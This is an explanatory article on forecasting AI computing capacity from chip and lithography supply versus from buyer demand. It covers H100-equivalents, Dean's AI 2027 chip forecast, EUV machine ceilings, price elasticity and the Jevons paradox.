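# Forecasting AI compute from supply or from demand, and whether demand has a limit

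## What is the difference between forecasting the supply of compute and the demand for it?

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, called AI accelerators or GPUs, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Training produces or improves a model, while inference means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and software firms that build on these models usually pay for inference by the token.

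Grid planners, chip makers, investors and governments all want to know how much compute the world will have in five or ten years. A supply-side forecast starts from what chip makers, data centre builders and power companies can deliver. A demand-side forecast starts from what developers and users will want to buy at given prices. Most long-range forecasts start from supply. They give the right total as long as supply is the binding constraint, meaning the limit that determines the actual quantity. If buyers run out of uses first, supply-side forecasts overstate how much compute people will use.

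### The units, and what they leave out

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a computing job is measured in operations, and the speed of a machine in operations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 2×10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format, so 100,000 of them would need 29 days at full speed. In practice chips fall well short of full speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of inference to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reached about 65 per cent of their stated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their stated memory speed.

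Numbers like 10^26 are hard to picture, so forecasters often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Totals also depend on which chips a forecaster includes. Epoch AI includes the main products of a few large designers, while AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, includes any chip at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100.

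The H100-equivalent leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for inference. To answer a request, a chip first processes all the input tokens together, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer one token at a time. It has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) from memory again for every new token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can write. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index credits Nvidia's GB300 with roughly 25 times an H100's capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks step by step. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit operations. Li also found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6×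 in one year*, that the world's agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold over a period in which its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

Companies tend to announce data centres in gigawatts, the unit that matters to the grid, but gigawatts are a poor measure of computing capacity unless one also knows the age of the chips. OpenAI disclosed 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts those figures to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Power rose nine- to tenfold while compute rose 17-fold, because newer chips do more computing per watt. A whole data centre also draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so one needs to know which of the two a figure in gigawatts refers to.

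Tokens per second is the measure of compute closest to what a user buys, but it is also the least consistent. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of total supply, could have produced at the end of 2025 if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the estimate was 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, it was 500 million, a 40-fold difference with the same chips and model.

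The number of tokens a machine can supply also depends on how slow a response users will accept. Nexithon Technologies cites a November 2026 benchmark result for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which produced about 48,900 tokens a second when it served 1,536 requests at once. Each user got about 32 tokens a second, and one request in ten took more than nine seconds to return its first token. With five requests at a time, the same class of machine produced about 800 tokens a second in total and 161 for each user. Token counts also depend on whether they include input. Google said that it served 1.2 billion tokens a second, which very likely includes both input and output. If there were eight input tokens for each output token, only about 130 million tokens a second would be output.

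### The stock of chips and the yearly additions

Whatever the unit, a forecaster has to say whether a figure is a stock, meaning all the capacity that exists on a given date, or a flow, meaning the capacity buyers add in a year or a quarter. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, because operators need a quarter or two to install the chips they receive.

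The stock of AI computing capacity and the flow of new capacity grow at different rates, and headline writers confuse the two. By Epoch AI's count, the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock can grow faster than sales because it started very small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate.

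A stall in sales would look quite different in the two series. The stock tripled in 2025, which means that buyers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents to an earlier 7 million. Suppose that they bought another 13 million in each of the next two years. Chip makers would report no growth at all, and the world's compute would still rise by two thirds in the first year and 40 per cent in the second. (This ignores worn-out chips, as Epoch AI's count does. Retirements hardly matter while the stock grows so fast, and would matter more in a stall.)

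### Demand and purchases

Economists use "demand" to mean how much buyers would take at each possible price, which can be drawn as a demand curve. The quantity actually bought is at most one point on that curve, and when sellers have run out, buyers get less than they would take at the current price.

Industry reports often write "demand" when they mean purchases, or plans to purchase. In a teaching calculator from Stanford, compute demand grows by 310 per cent a year by default. *The AI value chain*, an analysis by Gorshkov and Hentov at the asset manager State Street, puts the expected growth of demand at roughly 20 per cent. The figures differ partly because the calculator counts operations and the State Street analysts count data centre capacity. Neither figure is tied to a price, so neither measures demand in the economist's sense.

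The Stanford figure also defines demand as the growth in operations *consumed*. The calculator compares this growth with that of the scarcest input, electricity, at 15 per cent, and shows a shortfall of 295 percentage points a year. But chips must perform every operation that is consumed, so consumption cannot outgrow supply by that much for long. Part of the gap comes from comparing watts with operations when the operations per watt keep rising. The makers call the calculator a toy and not a forecasting model, which is fair, but the same mistake appears in work without that label.

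Epoch AI is more careful, and states that its estimate of token demand, between 200 million and 4 billion a second, is "at current prices". But it bases its estimate of growth on the tokens that Google and other providers have processed, which rose about tenfold in a year. Those figures measure sales, so they leave out every request that a provider turned away or that a customer never sent because of the cost. They also mix tokens from small, cheap models with tokens from large ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that its proxies are imperfect.

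Chip counts also measure sales rather than demand. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate the number of chips Nvidia shipped by dividing its revenue by an estimated price per chip. This is a good way to measure sales, but it can't show how many chips buyers would have taken had more been available. The investor Tunguz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, on "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute". The compute those projects would have used is part of demand, but it doesn't appear in any sales record.

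### How the two sides meet

A toy example shows when a forecaster can safely ignore demand. Suppose the world has a fixed capacity S of 100 units of compute, and buyers want a quantity Q = A·p^(−e). Here p is the unit price, and A is the general level of demand, which rises when more people use AI or find more uses for it. The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity they want for each one per cent fall in price.

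When capacity is fixed, the price adjusts until buyers want exactly the amount that exists. Setting Q equal to S gives p = (A/S)^(1/e). Suppose A and S are both 100, so the price is 1. If a much better model comes out and A triples, the quantity stays at 100 units and the price rises by a factor of 3^(1/e). That is a threefold rise at e = 1 and a ninefold rise at e = 0.5. At e = 2, buyers cut back more as the price climbs, so a 1.73-fold rise is enough to bring demand back to 100 units.

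In the opposite case, the world has 1,000 units, and owners will rent them out at any price down to 1, which just covers electricity and other running costs. Buyers want 100 units at that price, so 900 stand idle. If A triples, use triples to 300 and the price stays at 1, whatever the value of e. Adding another 1,000 units would only increase the number standing idle.

In both cases, the quantity used is the smaller of existing capacity and the amount buyers want at the lowest price owners will accept. A market can move from one case to the other, as it does in the table when capacity is 200.

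| Capacity S | Level of demand A | Quantity used | Price at e = 1 | Price at e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tight) | 100 → 300 | 100 → 100 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 1.73 |
| 200 (crossing) | 100 → 300 | 100 → 200 | 1 → 1.5 | 1 → 1.22 |
| 1,000 (idle) | 100 → 300 | 100 → 300 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |

A supply-side forecaster can be wrong about demand by a factor of three in the tight market and still get the quantity exactly right. In the idle market, the same forecaster correctly predicts 1,000 installed units but overstates their use at least threefold.

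The "smaller of" rule also applies within supply. Chips and power are useless without each other, so the Stanford calculator lets total supply grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input. This is a decent first approximation, but the calculator's makers note that real inputs depend on one another and that training and inference have different bottlenecks.

Demand is hard to infer from market prices, as recent rents for H100s show. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If the number of H100s for rent stayed the same, the toy formula puts the rise in A at 38 per cent for e = 1 and at 91 per cent for e = 2, and we can't tell from the price alone which is right. Both figures are probably too low, because SemiAnalysis also found that chips for rent on demand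 had sold out, so some customers could not get one at the going rate. Sellers also ration in ways other than price. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

It also matters which price one watches. The consulting firm BCG (2026) separates the price of a chip, the rent for a chip and the price of a token, which need not move together. An old chip's rent can rise while better software lowers the cost of a token.

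Supply stays fixed only for a while. High prices pay for new factories and power plants, and empty data centres discourage them, so demand helps determine supply in the long run. How long that takes is disputed. Gorshkov and Hentov call it a bold assumption that supply will follow demand, and they expect the shortfall to last for several years. They contrast this with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when investment ran ahead of actual traffic. A forecaster who counted cable in those years would have known the network's capacity but learned little about how much of it was used.

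### What each kind of forecast can answer

Forecasters can project chip counts forward to estimate total compute capacity and, to a large extent, who will own it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Import records also show where the hardware ends up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

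The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them, however. OpenAI has rented compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI therefore keeps a separate set of estimates, *AI Chip Users*, for the compute that developers use. These estimates don't show whether a chip was used for a bank's software or a student's essay, or where the end users are, since a data centre in Texas can serve someone in Jakarta.

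A forecaster has to model the buyers to learn which industries will use the compute, where their workers are and what they will pay. The price matters most to lenders. A bank that finances a data centre may know exactly how many chips the world will have in 2030 and still not know whether the rent will cover the loan, since the same 100 units in the toy market sold at a price of 1 or 3.

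## How is a supply-side forecast made, and why do forecasters choose it?

To forecast the supply of compute, an analyst usually lists the inputs, estimates how fast manufacturers can make more of each, and assumes that compute can grow only as fast as the slowest input allows. The inputs are physical objects such as silicon wafers, memory chips and lithography machines, and a handful of companies make most of them. Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, used this method in April 2025 for the compute forecast in AI 2027. A group of European writers extended his work to 2031 in 2026.

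### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. He calculated the increase by multiplying the growth in computing power per square millimetre of chip by the growth in the chip area manufacturers can produce.

He put the first rate at 1.35-fold a year, Epoch AI's historical trend, and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the Nvidia chip he thought would be standard by 2027, to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic on about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold gain in speed per unit of area in three years, close to the 2.46-fold gain (1.35 cubed) that the trend predicts.

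To estimate chip area, Dean looked at three inputs. The first is silicon wafers, on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC prints the processors. The second is high-bandwidth memory, or stacks of fast memory chips, which memory makers led by the Korean company SK Hynix supply. The third is advanced packaging, which puts the processor and memory side by side on a common base with very dense wiring. TSMC also dominates this step.

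Dean thought wafers were very unlikely to run short. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's output on its two most advanced production lines, and he calculated that they would need no more than about 40 per cent by 2027 even if chip production doubled every year. Supplies of packaging and memory were tighter. Manufacturers had expanded both about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging only 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected the same growth for memory. Dean expected both companies to double their capacity each year instead. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks harder to make, and got annual growth of about 1.65-fold for both packaging and memory.

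1.35 times 1.65 is 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25. Compute that grows 2.25 times a year grows 9.3 times in the 2.75 years from March 2025 to December 2027, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 93 million, or roughly 100 million. His yearly figures are below.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
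| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New compute (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Spending on AI data centres | $110bn | $270bn | $400bn | $600bn | $1tn |
| Power needed by AI data centres (gigawatts) | 5 | 9 | 15 | 29 | 62 |

The third row is the product of the first two, apart from rounding. So 2.25 is strictly the growth factor for yearly production, but Dean also applies it to the stock. This causes no error if the stock is already growing at that rate, which requires a year's production to make up 56 per cent (1 − 1/2.25) of the stock at the end of the year. In his figures for 2024, it made up 59 per cent.

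The assumption that packaging and memory capacity would double matters much more, and it is a judgement call. If Dean had assumed that suppliers would only meet their plans of 1.6-fold growth, and had made the same deduction for manufacturing getting harder, the forecast would have been for compute to grow 1.8-fold a year and reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. If Dean had assumed that capacity would double and manufacturing would get no harder, the forecast would have been about 150 million. So reasonable people using Dean's method in April 2025 could have made forecasts that differed threefold.

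### A ceiling from lithography machines

Dean expected wafers to become the limit on chip production after 2027 and slow its growth to about 1.25-fold a year. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in a world with advanced AI. They start from about 30 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the beginning of 2026. The AI Futures Project had originally forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030, but Juijn and colleagues expect slower growth. They forecast that it will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, when capacity will total about 370 gigawatts.

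According to an earlier draft of its forecast, the European group got the number by extending the AI Futures Project's forecast by a year. The AI Futures Project had lowered its own figure for 2030 to 300 gigawatts, and the group extended it with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. Any logistic curve levels off at the top, so the forecast needs an independent reason to expect a plateau. The group's reason is the supply of EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them in volume, and each costs $300 million to $400 million.

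In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated how many EUV lithography machines are needed to supply the chips for a gigawatt of data centre capacity. Filling a gigawatt with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre line. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Memory and supporting chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine can expose 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so it makes nearly 600,000 passes a year. A gigawatt therefore requires about three and a half machines running for a year.

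Chip makers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to deliver 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to about 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to roughly 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could produce 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

Juijn and colleagues use the same fleet of EUV machines to estimate that the world could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031. They assume that half of this capacity goes to AI, because phones and laptops also need chips made on these machines, and memory or packaging may run short first. That leaves 390 to 430 gigawatts for AI. Their forecast is slightly below this limit, since chip makers would have to add about 340 gigawatts to the existing 30. This is around 40 per cent of everything the machines could produce.

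The energy analytics firm Enverus starts from the same machines and the same few manufacturers as *Europe 2031*, but expects AI's share to be smaller. It estimates that AI took 20 to 25 per cent of EUV passes in 2025 and will take about 30 per cent by 2030, and that chip makers will produce 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. *Europe 2031* forecasts 1.25-fold growth in the final year, to a total of 373 gigawatts. That adds about 75 gigawatts, three times Enverus's central figure. Part of the gap may come from the units, since a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, but doubling the Enverus figure still leaves *Europe 2031* 50 per cent higher.

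### How the forecasts compare with chip sales

Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and Dean had forecast 18 million. His forecast was very good, particularly as most of Epoch AI's own estimates for individual chips have 90 per cent intervals that span a factor of about two. But two of his errors partly cancelled. He thought the world had 8.5 million at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million, and expected buyers to add 11 million in 2025, when they added about 13 million.

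Dean's forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 is probably too low. Yearly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If they did so again in 2026, buyers would add about 32 million H100-equivalents and end the year with 52 million. Li reported in November 2026 that total compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, which also leads to 52 million if that rate holds for the calendar year.

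Epoch AI found some evidence that the growth of additions has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. Shipments of Google's chips, however, were speeding up. Somala and You report in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The number of chips rose by about 65 per cent, and a shift to more powerful models accounts for the rest of the increase.

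Dean's forecast was nearly right about chips but much too low on electricity. He estimated that AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts in 2025, while *Europe 2031* gives 30 gigawatts for the start of 2026. He had assumed about 750 watts for each H100-equivalent, but 30 gigawatts divided among 20 million H100-equivalents is 1,500 watts each.

Dean also seems to have picked the wrong bottleneck. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found in March that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers had become one of the biggest constraints and that the shortage of packaging was easing. Dean had measured AI's needs against the 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines together. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were moving their main AI chips to the 3-nanometre line, where they had to compete with Apple and other phone makers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 per cent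 of that line's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. They expected TSMC to run the line above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, but thought a shortage of factory floor space would keep the company from meeting demand for two years.

TSMC's packaging plans look about right in hindsight, though Dean expected the company to beat them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* collects industry estimates of 35,000 to 40,000 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. Between the midpoints of the first and last ranges, capacity grew about 1.6-fold a year, as announced. Total compute still grew faster than Dean forecast, so chip makers must have made up the difference in other ways, such as more powerful chips or packaging from other firms. A forecaster can therefore get an input wrong and the total roughly right,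 which is reassuring for the method. But this also makes a good total weak evidence for the reasoning behind it, and that reasoning matters more in longer-range forecasts.

### Why forecasters start from supply

Forecasting from supply has a practical advantage, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, because the picture of supply is "much more concrete" than that of demand. How many tokens a law firm will want in 2030, for example, depends on how capable models become and how quickly people adopt them, and both are hard to forecast. Analysts can base a supply forecast on things they can already observe, such as TSMC's revenue or the number of cranes on a building site.

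Long lead times also make supply easier to forecast. Dylan Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, so work has probably already started on any factory that will make chips in 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates future data centre capacity from land purchases, permits and turbine purchases. Lead times help less with forecasts further ahead. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, so today's building sites are little help in forecasting the data centres of 2031, and Patel says that by 2035 the error bars are so large that it is hard to make an estimate. Some projects also finish late, and Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, predicted at the end of 2025 that many data centre projects would fall behind schedule in 2026.

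People who disagree about AI can also agree on a supply-side forecast of chips. Dean writes that his estimates of production and ownership are relatively independent of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research by the end of 2027, so a reader who finds the scenario far-fetched can still use them. Juijn and colleagues likewise note that the forecast they built on does not presuppose its makers' other predictions about AI. A demand-side forecast would have to take a position on the questions about AI on which people disagree.

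The fourth reason is a claim about the market rather than method. Juijn and colleagues write that, because demand is rising so fast, the chip industry is already producing "at close to maximum capacity". They therefore argue that a European building programme would change where the world's compute is located but leave the total almost unchanged. If the claim is true, a forecaster can calculate the total from supply alone, as in the tight market of the toy example. For the rise in demand they cite Epoch AI's essay, whose estimates span a 20-fold range and are, by Epoch's own account, highly uncertain. Even if the industry is producing at full capacity in 2026, it may not be in 2031. A forecaster who assumes it will be has to assume that demand will keep up for five years, which is itself a demand forecast.

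### Demand assumptions inside supply forecasts

These models depend indirectly on demand, because suppliers decide how much to build by estimating how much they will sell. In his discussion of packaging, Dean says that TSMC expected demand for AI chips to grow 50 per cent a year, so he did not expect it to expand its packaging lines too aggressively. The figure from SK Hynix was also a projection of demand. The 1.65 in Dean's multiplication therefore came from two companies' demand forecasts, which Dean adjusted upwards because he thought they were too cautious.

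The ceiling from lithography machines has the same origin. According to Dylan Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic know how much compute they need, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and each company further up the supply chain cuts the figure again, in some cases by half. ASML and the firms that make its mirrors and lasers consider going from 60 machines a year to 100 a fast expansion. Patel says hardly anyone at these companies foresees demand for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Part of the limit is technical, since the mirrors alone require extraordinary precision. But the figure of 700 machines also reflects what ASML and its suppliers currently believe about AI, which can change.

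Orders may already have begun to raise the ceiling on supply. According to Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investment newsletter, ASML announced after its second-quarter results in 2026 that it would raise production capacity for its standard EUV machines by about 30 per cent in 2027. That would take capacity from 70 machines to about 91, while Patel had expected 80 a few months earlier. The increase was a response to orders, but the extra 11 machines would raise the ceiling only slightly, by enough for about 3 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

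Someone also has to pay for the chips. Dean's table puts world spending on AI data centres at $1 trillion in 2027, and he expects developers with revenues in the tens of billions to drive the growth. He projects that the leading AI company's revenue will rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, when its computing costs will be $100 billion. He cites the forecasting group FutureSearch, which found that a company growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in revenue in four years would be the fastest ever to do so, though in line with a trend towards faster growth. Dean describes the revenue projection as far more conditional on the scenario's rapid AI progress than the chip forecast is. This weakens the claim of independence, because without the revenue it is hard to see who would buy the chips.

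Expected revenue also determines who owns the chips in Dean's forecast. He predicts that Meta's share of the world's compute will fall from 12 to 9 per cent because income from its largely open models would not justify building as aggressively as its rivals. He doesn't consider whether expected income could be too low to justify such building for all the buyers at once, which would reduce total compute.

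*Europe 2031* implies even larger sums. Dylan Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt at about $50 billion, so the 75 gigawatts added in the final year would cost about $3.8 trillion. Dean and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumed hardware would get cheaper when they equated $2 trillion with 66 gigawatts in 2030. At that rate, the 75 gigawatts would cost about $2.3 trillion. Buyers will spend that much only if they expect customers to pay for the results, so the forecast also depends on an assumption about revenue in the 2030s.

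### Do higher prices bring more supply?

In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, an essay written for Sequoia when the H100 was Nvidia's main product, David Cahn argued that suppliers would build too little even if buyers wanted far more compute than planned and would pay extra for it. A factory that TSMC builds for Nvidia is a risk for TSMC and a benefit to Nvidia, so TSMC does best with just enough capacity to serve Nvidia, and it has the bargaining power to insist on this. Cahn predicted that TSMC would always build less than its customers asked for. Makers of generators and cooling equipment found the orders from technology companies almost hard to believe, and worried that they would be left with empty factories if they doubled capacity.

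The history of 3-nanometre wafers fits this account well. Chiam and colleagues note that the AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025. Dylan Patel adds that TSMC would rather give wafers to Amazon's ordinary processors than to Amazon's AI chips, because it considers the processors a steadier business. Google realised late how much capacity it would need for 2026, and when it asked for more, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10 per cent.

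Dwarkesh Patel and Dean took nearly the opposite view in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay from Dwarkesh Podcast. They argued that chip factories cost so little compared with the value of what they make that buyers could pay suppliers to expand. TSMC had invested $150 billion across its whole business in five years, and Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for the last three of those years. They estimated that about $6 billion of depreciation on TSMC's plant became $200 billion of revenue for Nvidia.

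They conclude that one should not "underrate the elasticity of supply", and their best example is gas turbines. The three largest makers together expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with roughly 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, and they invested about $5 billion a year. If the technology companies paid double to get their turbines sooner, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost, so doubling its price would add another 7 per cent, which might be well worth paying to avoid leaving expensive chips idle.

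They know that turbine makers hesitate to expand because of what happened in the early 2000s, when the companies grew rapidly to meet an expected surge in electricity demand and the collapse that followed almost bankrupted some of them. A factory that earns normal margins over several decades makes sense only if demand for AI lasts for 10 to 30 years. The proposed remedy is to offer margins so high that the factory pays for itself in a couple of years. Cahn had already seen a version of this, with cloud companies promising to buy several years' output in advance and signing leases of 15 or 20 years before developers would break ground. The two sides agree on why suppliers hold back, but disagree about how much of the risk buyers can take over and how quickly factories appear once they have.

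How quickly supply responds to higher spending seems to depend on the input. Packaging was the bottleneck in 2023, but TSMC's packaging capacity then grew nearly fivefold in two years, which is very fast for heavy industry. Wafer capacity has been much slower to expand, because TSMC must put up a building before it can install any machines. EUV machines are the hardest case. The three and a half needed for a gigawatt of compute cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data centre, so buyers could pay several times the price without adding much to their total costs. But whatever buyers pay, the few hundred specialists at Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors, cannot be trained quickly (Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there work on the mirrors), and each finished machine takes many months to ship, reassemble and test.

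In the meantime, AI companies can outbid other users of the same factories. Chiam and colleagues estimate that moving a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. But prices can also discourage manufacturers from producing for AI, as they can with memory. The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and manufacturers used to accept this because high-bandwidth memory was more profitable. The shortage then drove up the price of ordinary memory until it was about as profitable or more so, so AI chip makers will probably have to pay more to persuade manufacturers to switch more production to high-bandwidth memory. If compute became valuable enough, chip makers could also go back to older lithography machines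 and less efficient designs, though Dylan Patel thinks this is unlikely.

A supply-side forecast can leave out demand as long as suppliers are more cautious than their customers, so Cahn's argument is, perhaps unintentionally, a good defence of the method. Suppose that a factory takes three years to build and its owner plans for growth of 50 per cent a year, as TSMC did, while the amount that buyers want at today's price grows 2.25-fold a year. After three years the owner has 3.4 times the original capacity and buyers want 11.4 times. A forecaster who counted factories would get the quantity sold exactly right. If the two growth rates were swapped, about 70 per cent of the capacity would stand idle, and the same method would give a forecast more than three times too high.

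Dwarkesh Patel's argument makes the method harder to defend beyond a few years. If enough money can get factories, turbines and eventually lithography machines built, then compute in the 2030s will depend on how much buyers are willing to spend. In their essay, he and Dean started with investment and calculated compute from it. In one scenario, AI sets off an economic boom and investment accelerates; in the other, investment growth crashes around 2029 and then settles at 5 per cent a year from 2032. Both scenarios use the same assumptions about chip technology.

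## What does it mean to call demand for compute unbounded?

People who call demand for compute unbounded may mean one of three things. The first is that people would always find a use for more compute if it were free. The second is that buyers spend more in total as the price falls. The third is that, at prices that cover the cost of supply, buyers will want more compute than anyone can deliver within the forecast period. A supply-side forecast needs only the third claim, which can be true even if demand has a limit.

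The demand curve from the toy example, Q = A·p^(−e), shows how much these claims differ. With e = 0.8, the quantity that buyers want grows without limit as the price approaches zero, but their total spending falls towards zero.

With e = 1.1, quantity and spending both grow without limit as the price falls, but most of the world's chips could still stand idle. Suppose buyers want 100 units of compute at a price of 1, the world has 1,000 units, and running costs are 0.5 per unit. At a price of 0.5, buyers want only 214 units. They would want all 1,000 only if the price fell to about 0.12, which is too far below running costs for any owner to accept. A supply-side forecast that assumed all 1,000 units were in use would therefore overstate use almost fivefold.

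A forecast based on supply can also be right when demand has a limit. Suppose that people could never use more than 10,000 units, even if they were free, but would pay almost any price for the first few thousand. If manufacturers can deliver only 1,000 units by 2031, a forecaster who looks at factory capacity will get the quantity right.

### Excess demand at what price, and until when?

Whether there is a shortage of compute depends on its price. Suppose capacity is 100 units, A is 300 and e is 1. Buyers then want 300 units at a price of 1 but only 75 at a price of 4. If compute is priced at what it costs to supply, demand exceeds capacity when that cost is 1 per unit but not when it is 4.

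As in the toy example, owners of existing chips will accept any price that covers their running costs. For chips not yet made, the price also has to cover the hardware and a return on the investment. The conditions for the shortage claim are therefore harder to meet in later years, because more of the forecast capacity has yet to be built.

Some evidence for "unlimited" demand comes from people who pay nothing for extra use. *How should AI be priced?*, a Toulouse School of Economics interview, gives the example of Anthropic's monthly subscriptions, which range from $20 to $200. Subscribers pay nothing for one more token until they reach their plan's limit. Those who keep hitting the limit clearly want more tokens at no extra charge, but that doesn't show they would pay what those tokens cost to produce.

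A shortage claim also needs a date. In *There's not enough AI*, Tunguz quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who called the demand that Amazon already has for 2028 "striking". If Jassy is right, his remark supports a forecast for 2028 but not one for 2035.

### Elasticity and the Jevons paradox

Total spending is price times quantity, so on the same demand curve it equals A·p^(1−e). If the price falls tenfold and nothing else changes, spending is multiplied by 10^(e−1). The table shows this factor for several elasticities.

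| Elasticity e | Quantity after a tenfold price cut | Total spending after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 0.8 | 6.3× | 0.63× |
| 1 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.1 | 12.6× | 1.26× |
| 1.5 | 31.6× | 3.16× |

Spending rises after a price cut only if e is greater than 1. The same condition determines whether making AI more efficient increases or decreases the total compute used. Suppose engineers find a way to produce a token with a tenth of the compute, and sellers pass on the whole saving. The price falls tenfold, and buyers want 10^e times as many tokens. Total compute is therefore multiplied by 10^e/10, or 10^(e−1), and so is spending.

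The economist William Stanley Jevons described a case of this kind in 1865. He observed that coal consumption soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for a given task (Fortune, 2026). Economists call extra use caused by greater efficiency a rebound effect, and call it the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. If people used AI exactly as before, a tenfold efficiency gain would cut compute use by 90 per cent. With e = 0.8, compute use falls by only 37 per cent, so the rebound cancels about 59 per cent of the saving. With e = 1.1, the extra use exceeds the saving, so total compute use rises.

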